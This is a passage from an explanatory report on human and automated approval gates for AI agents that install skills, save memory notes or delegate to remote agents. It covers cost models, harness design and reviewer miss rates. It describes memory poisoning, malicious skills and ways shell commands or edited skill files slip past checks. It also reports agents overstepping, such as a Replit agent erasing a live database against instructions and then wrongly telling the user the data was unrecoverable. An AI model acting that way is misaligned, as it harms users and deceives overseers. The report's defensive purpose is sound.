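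After the delegation, the firm also has to deal with people outside it. It may have to warn the tile supplier that a stranger has its invoices and tell the port which letters to disregard. An approval request showing the recipient and the attachments would have taken the owner perhaps a minute to review.

### Payments, deletions and shell commands

Other actions can do more damage in that minute. A fraudulent £50,000 payment could ruin the firm before the next session starts. A shell command, a text instruction to the computer's operating system, could erase the firm's accounts. A poisoned note does nothing until the assistant recalls it, so the firm has at least some time to find it.

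Most guidance concentrates on these immediate harms. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* places agents that carry out high-risk writes, deletions and financial actions without review at its lowest level of security maturity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want human approval for actions where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Microsoft's advice on step-up approval has a similar focus.

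No major official or vendor guide appears to single out skill installation, memory writes and remote delegation as one class that needs its own approval. The grouping is analytical, so it is only as good as the premises behind it. Several guides come close, though:

- OpenAI's table of eight kinds of failure includes supply-chain compromise, memory poisoning and abuse of delegation. It recommends reviewing new capabilities and stored context, but the same table covers everything from data leaks to runaway costs.
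- The six government agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions. They would also forbid agents to start unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of who granted the authority. For memory, they recommend monitoring.
- The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body, mentions memory management, tool authorisation and delegation together, but as design choices that can contain or worsen an attack. Its advice on confirmation covers high-stakes or irreversible actions in general.
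- NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* requires human review for write actions, and for output that another agent will use with no person in between. It also bars agents from installing packages from arbitrary sources.

AWS's *Security design principles* similarly calls for separating memory, tools and communication channels along trust boundaries, and keeping human approval for "critical actions". A firm could reasonably read that phrase to include all three capabilities, but it would have to decide that itself.

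The argument supports adding these three actions to the list of gated actions, but not ranking them above payments or deletions. The new gates would be easy to avoid if shell commands were left off the list, because copying a folder with a shell command installs a skill, and adding a line to a file can write to memory. The devinism installer used a command of this kind.

Requiring approval only for immediate actions is also insufficient, because a poisoned memory can mislead the person who approves a payment, as in Sotiropoulos's example of the finance worker.

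### When a review is worth its cost

A firm can decide which of these actions to review by comparing the expected saving with the cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is part of an attack, $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches an attack, $L$ the loss if it succeeds and $c$ the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, the firm pays $c$ and still expects to lose $p(1-d)L$ to attacks the reviewer misses. Review is cheaper when

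$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Each of the four premises raises $p$ or $L$ in this calculation. Extending trust to an outsider raises $p$. An effect that lasts or is hard to undo raises $L$, which should include the losses in every later session until someone discovers the attack. If the action also hides later requests from the user, $L$ rises further because the user has fewer chances to limit the loss.

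The values in the next table are illustrative, except $p$ for the skill, which is the 0.16% share of skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. The costs of the two reviews correspond to four minutes and one minute of work at $30 an hour.

| Action | $p$ | $d$ | $L$ | Expected saving | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a skill from a public catalogue | 0.0016 | 0.3 | $50,000 | $24.00 | $2.00 |
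| Save a routine note | 0.00001 | 0.3 | $50,000 | $0.15 | $0.50 |

Reviewing the skill saves twelve times what it costs, and it remains worthwhile under other estimates of the share of malicious skills. Using the 400 that Wang and colleagues confirmed among 150,108 would raise the saving to about $40, and counting only the 95 skills that Liu and colleagues found to show clear malicious intent would lower it to about $14. Review would still be worthwhile if a careful owner also wrongly rejected 2% of good skills, each worth $500 to the firm, which would add a cost of about $10.

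A good automatic scan can make a further human review not worth its cost. A skill that passed the earlier scanner, which caught 97% of malicious skills, would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being malicious, so the review would save about 75 cents and cost $2. But SkillDetonate, the source of that 97%, caught only 87% of the real malicious skills it could run. At that rate, the review would save about $3 after a clean scan, which is more than it costs. Both results assume that the owner would still catch 30% of what the scanner missed, although those attacks may be harder for her to recognise too.

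The least certain number is $d$, since the 30% is only an assumption and $d$ changes with the reviewer's workload and expectations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a shallow review is rational when the consequences of a mistake seem remote. They will seem remote to an owner who has approved 500 harmless notes. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that overly frequent requests can make reviews worse.

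Nobody has measured $p$ for delegation, but the owner can calculate how high it must be to justify a review. If a hostile agent could cost her $20,000 and a review costs $2, then with the same $d$ a review is worth its cost if more than 1 in 3,000 such delegations would go to a hostile agent. A review seems a reasonable precaution for an agent the assistant has found in a catalogue, but it is probably unnecessary for the twentieth routine question to a broker she has used for years.

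Routine notes fail the test, and there are many of them. If the assistant saves 1,000 notes a month, reviewing them all would cost $500 and prevent an expected loss of $150. However, the test treats each note separately, while a false note can lead to further false notes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a model that includes this effect. Its expected cost per action is

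$$T(a) = c_r(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a)$$

where $a$ is the share of actions the agent takes without review, $c_r$ is the cost of reviewing one action, $h$ is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and $\beta$ measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If $\beta$ is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything when $h$ exceeds $c_r$ and nothing otherwise. In the model's example with spreading errors, it is worth reviewing about a fifth of actions even when the harm from each is only about a third of the review cost. When the harm is 80% of the review cost, it is worth reviewing almost all of them. The model is conceptual and assumes that a reviewer catches every problem, so its percentages are no guide to the firm's own policy. It does show why a firm should not dismiss memory review because a typical note is harmless.

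The model also treats all actions as equally risky, but the assistant's notes vary greatly in risk. If a review costs 50 cents, then by the simple test any note with more than about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being hostile is worth checking. A preference the owner has just typed should fall well below that threshold. A note based on an outside email could be above it, especially if it names a bank account, an email address or a company to deal with. So could any note that a skill has written or that changes the rules for when the assistant asks for permission.

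Suppose 50 of the month's 1,000 notes meet one of those descriptions and carry 90% of the total risk. Reviewing only those 50 would cost $25 and prevent an expected loss of $135. Reviewing the other 950 would cost $475 and prevent an expected loss of $15.

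## How an approval step is built, and where it fails

The owner can review those 50 notes only if software picks them out and holds each one until she decides. If she only tells the assistant to ask first, a hostile email could lead the model to ignore the instruction. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code the program enforces the permission rules, and nothing in a prompt changes what it allows.

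### From tool call to receipt

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on adding approvals to agent systems, treats an approval as permission for one exact action, never for a goal. Suppose the assistant wants to pass the customs dispute to the broker's agent. A full approval step would go like this:

1. The harness holds the call, so nothing reaches the broker yet.
2. It checks that the required fields are there, that the broker and the shipment exist, and that the firm's rules allow the assistant to make such a request at all. If any check fails, the harness refuses without troubling the owner.
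3. It classifies the action by its effect. A shell command that copies a folder into the skills directory counts as an installation, whatever the tool is called.
4. It writes a complete record of the pending action, including the recipient, the message, the attachments and the permissions. The record also lists anything that must still be true when the action runs, for example that nobody has filed the dispute already.
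5. It shows the owner the literal values from that record, not the model's summary of them.
6. The owner answers over a channel the assistant cannot write to, such as an app on her phone. If the request went to the shared inbox, the assistant might be able to answer it.
7. The harness ties her answer to a hash of the record, her identity, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
8. Just before sending the task, it checks all of this again. It then sends the task once.
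9. It logs who approved what and confirms the result with the outside system.

The final check matters because an agent can misreport what it did. The slides cite a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent told its user that the data could not be recovered, but a restore worked.

Attackers can also manipulate the approval request so that a person approves a different action from the one it appears to describe. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser agent that takes the text of each request from the action it is about to perform and shows it outside the web page. Attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time without this design, depending on the model, and never with it. However, the benchmark had only 24 scenarios, and a program stood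 in for the human approver. The result therefore supports the design of the request but doesn't show that a busy person will read it.

### The gap between check and use

Suppose the owner opens the request for the Portuguese tax skill at 10:00, the publisher releases a new version at 10:10, and she approves at 10:20. If the harness then downloads the latest version, it installs a version she never saw. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes follow-up research that found such flaws in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

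One countermeasure in *Mind the Gap* (2025), the first study of these flaws in agents built on language models, rewrites the user's request so that the agent checks the situation again immediately before acting. That helps with honest mistakes, but it relies on the model to do the checking. A harness can enforce the check itself. Let $x_s$ be the record the owner saw, $x_n$ the record at the moment of execution and $H$ the hash function. Let $t$ be the current time, $t_e$ the expiry time, $n$ the approval's single-use number and $N$ the set of numbers already used. The harness runs the action only if

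$$H(x_n) = H(x_s), \quad t < t_e \quad \text{and} \quad n \notin N$$

The hash detects a changed attachment or a new version of a skill. The single-use number prevents the assistant from sending two tasks on one approval. The expiry time, 15 minutes in UT Austin's example, limits how long an approval stays valid, since circumstances can change while the record stays the same. The owner might, for instance, settle the dispute with the port by phone. If a check fails, the harness should prepare a new request rather than reuse the old approval.

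OpenClaw does much of this for commands on a paired computer. According to its *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw prepares one execution plan and stores it with the approval request. After the user approves, it runs the stored plan, but rejects the run if the caller has changed the command, the working folder, the agent or the session. For a script, it also tries to tie the approval to one local file, and refuses to run if it cannot identify exactly one file or if that file has changed.

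OpenClaw describes the file check as best effort because a script can load other files. An approved script could also download new instructions each time it runs, as the Moltbook skill did, without changing the file that OpenClaw checks.

Memory and delegation each need a further precaution. Many memory systems rewrite an entry or merge it with an older one before storing it, so the owner should approve the final wording rather than the draft. With delegation, the hash covers the outgoing message but not what the broker's agent does next. If that agent later asks for more invoices, the assistant must get the owner's approval again, unless the request falls within limits the owner has already set.

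### What the approver has to see

A generic question such as "Allow this tool?" gives the owner almost nothing to judge. She needs different facts for each capability.

| Action | What the request should show |
|---|---|
| Installing a skill | The publisher and whether anyone has verified it; a hash of the whole folder; changes since the last version; the files, commands and websites the skill can use; any remote page it takes instructions from |
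| Writing to memory | The exact text; its source; which later tasks will load it and for how long; any entry it replaces |
| Delegating to a remote agent | The recipient's verified identity; the message and every attachment; the authority granted; when that authority expires; whether the recipient may delegate further |

An approval request that read only "Update supplier notes?" would make the change to the timber supplier's false address look harmless. A better request would show the new address next to the old one, give the source as an unverified outside email, and include a warning that the assistant will use the note whenever it writes to this supplier. The owner could then check the address by phoning the supplier on a number she already has.

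Showing only the literal text of an action can also mislead the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. The request should therefore plainly describe the effect as well as show the command, and the harness should generate that description from the action wherever it can.

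Too much detail creates the opposite problem, since few people will read 500 lines of instructions to approve a skill. For updates, showing only the changes helps. For new skills, OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains that if a firm's own installation policy raises a warning and the text for review would exceed 4,000 characters, the software stops the installation before asking anyone to approve it.

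### How current products handle the three capabilities

Most products ask for approval when an agent runs a command or changes something in an outside system. These requests cover some skill installations and some delegations, but very few memory writes.

OpenClaw has the most specific check on skills. An operator can supply a program that returns "allow", "warn" or "block" for each installation. After a warning, the user has to type the skill's name, and OpenClaw runs the program again before continuing. However, the agent picks up an edited SKILL.md on its next turn, so anyone who can write to a skills folder can avoid the installation check. OpenClaw advises users to restrict who can change these folders.

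Claude Code now starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, in which a second model reviews many actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, this reviewer by default blocks commands that download and run code, which would stop some malicious skills. It also checks each message Claude sends to another agent. Approval of skills that arrive inside a project still depends mainly on whether the user trusts the project.

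In Mistral's agent, Work, the user has to approve any action that creates, changes, sends or deletes data in a connected tool. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the user can approve one action, decline it, or allow that function for the rest of the session. This last option, "Always allow", is convenient for looking things up but risky for sending email, because a user who allows it for one harmless message also approves any later message in that session, including one to a stranger.

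| Product | Installing a skill | Writing to memory | Delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Optional policy allows, warns or blocks; edited skills load without it | Command approvals do not cover notes saved with the file tools | Operators can limit which agents may receive work, or turn delegation off |
| Claude Code | Trust question for the whole project; reviewer blocks downloaded code | Claude writes its own notes; importing outside files into project instructions needs approval | Reviewer checks tasks for subagents and messages to other agents |
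| Mistral Work | Administrators can switch a skill on for a whole workspace | Approval rule covers connected tools | Approval before sending anything through a connected tool |

The delegation controls in OpenClaw and Claude Code mainly concern agents on the user's own system. They would not show the shop-fitting firm what authority a customs broker's agent was about to receive.

Memory has the weakest controls. Anthropic describes Claude Code's "auto memory" as notes that Claude writes itself, and Claude Code loads them at the start of every conversation. Its approval dialog covers instruction files imported from outside the project, but not new notes. In OpenClaw, the agent can save a note with its ordinary file tools, which never trigger a command approval. Systems such as HERMES also write summaries without a request from the user. ChatGPT and Claude saved nearly all the false memories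 in Pulipaka and colleagues' website tests.

A firm can add its own check in some of these products. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that runs before a tool call. The firm could use one to hold any edit to the assistant's memory files for approval, though a script that wrote to the files directly might still bypass it.

The best comparison of OpenAI's products is in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which tested five commercial agents in May and June. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting and offered no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, which operates a remote browser, the researchers could not set permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked the user for approval by default and offered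 an automated reviewer that the user could turn on for all tools at once.

The same tests showed that a setting may give users less control than it appears to. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even though the user had selected "Needs approval", apparently because it treated the request as consent. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not withdraw a folder permission from an old session. Both companies may have changed this behaviour since.

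### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when a request needs thought.

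Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing human approval with its own reviewer. Neither limitation easily explains the decline within sessions, because the same conditions applied throughout.

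This pattern fits older research on security warnings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of habituation, in which people paid less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly. In the paper's survey of 107 software practitioners, 47.7% reported reading agents' permission requests carefully, 33.6% reported skimming them and 20.6% reported approving them by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so practitioners are probably less careful than these figures indicate.

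People without a software background did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. Some participants decided on every action, others saw only the requests that a reviewing model passed on, and the rest set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for four kinds of action.

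| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Participants asked to approve each action blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because Yan described each action in plain language and showed only 18. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Calling an airport without permission is also much less serious than running a dangerous command.

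Cutting the number of prompts did not improve decisions here. The reviewing model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the moment of action, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The results do suggest that people approve actions that look useful, even if they never asked for them.

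None of these studies tested skill installation, memory writes or delegation to a remote agent. If the shop-fitting firm's owner caught only 13.6% of malicious skills, reviewing an installation in the earlier cost example would save about $11 instead of $24, for $2 of her time. The review would still be worthwhile, but she would let most attacks through.

### Fewer prompts and narrower permissions

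One response to fatigue is to ask for approval only for actions that matter. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A request to delegate to an unknown company should stand out more if the owner hasn't already approved 40 routine file edits that morning.

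An allowlist reduces prompts by letting the agent take certain actions without asking. Its value depends on how narrow the entries are. An entry for one named script is limited, but one that covers any Python program allows almost anything. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let commands bypass its reviewer.

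Skills can also widen an allowlist. OpenClaw has an optional setting that automatically allows the programs that known skills refer to. OpenClaw recommends leaving it off where the user needs strict control, because when it is on, approving a skill also approves later commands the user hasn't seen.

Software that groups actions for the user can also make mistakes. Yan tested a model that sorted tools into categories such as spending and deleting. When a simulated user had banned a category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Actions that install skills or write to memory need fixed rules based on the files and services they touch, supplemented by a model's judgement.

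### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a model that approves or blocks another agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the original version worked:

1. Claude Code lets through tools that only read data, and edits to files inside the project, without consulting the reviewer.
2. For other actions, the reviewer gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
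3. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer reasons through the case before making a final decision.
4. Claude receives any refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls but not the tool results, so a hostile instruction in an email can't reach it directly. It also doesn't see Claude's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. When Claude delegates to a subagent, the reviewer checks the task before the subagent receives it, then checks the subagent's actions before the results come back. If the second check finds a problem, the only result is a warning.

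Published miss rates vary widely depending on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the highest rate, which comes from an outside stress test.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
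| 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| Outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The original reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The 81% comes from deliberately ambiguous scenarios, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use. Many of the risky changes in those scenarios were file edits that never reached the reviewer, and an agent might change an instruction file in the same way.

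Auto mode clearly beat the human testers at catching obvious dangers. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have helped little, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode's reviewer missed. A more attentive person might catch more, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

The same article reports an injection test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Much of this result is due to the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even with the permission checks turned off. The effect of a reviewer is clearer in Codex, where an automated reviewer reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, though OpenAI has since released a newer version.

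Withholding tool results from the reviewer is a serious weakness when it checks memory writes. A note about the timber supplier's new address is dangerous because it came from a stranger, but the reviewer can't detect this without access to the email. Anthropic accepts this loss of provenance in return for better resistance to injection. The harness could pass the note's source label to the reviewer without exposing it to the email.

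### Quarantine, sandboxes and refusal by default

Quarantine avoids interrupting the owner for every suspicious note. The harness stores each suspicious note separately, and the assistant can mention it but not act on it. Once a week, the owner reviews the waiting notes and approves, corrects or deletes them. Quarantine requires reliable source labels, which many memory systems lack, and an attacker could fill the queue with trivial notes so that the owner reviews them carelessly. It also delays useful facts, though a fact such as a supplier's billing schedule can usually wait a few days.

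A sandbox limits the damage from a mistaken approval. OpenClaw can make the agent's workspace read-only, which prevents the agent from editing files there, including its standing instructions, but also from saving useful notes there. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled environment. This greater willingness makes sense for running a test program but not for a delegation, because documents sent to a broker have already left the sandbox.

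When nobody is available to answer, the safe default is to refuse. OpenClaw blocks a command that needs approval if it cannot reach anyone, unless the operator has changed that setting. In unattended runs with no chosen permission mode, recent versions of Claude Code deny any call that would need approval, unless a developer has arranged another way to approve it. According to Anthropic, auto mode also denies an action if the company's server is reviewing the session but returns no verdict.

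Refusal by default pushes users to approve things in advance. Someone who finds an overnight job stuck at its second step may give the agent unlimited permission the next night. In 80 of the 290 file-mishap reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. UT Austin suggests that a blocked agent should return a short explanation and a prepared next action for someone to approve later. The invoice assistant could queue the broker request and continue with other invoices. Installing a skill can nearly always wait until the owner is back, but a customs dispute may have a deadline, so she would need to name someone who can approve it in her absence.
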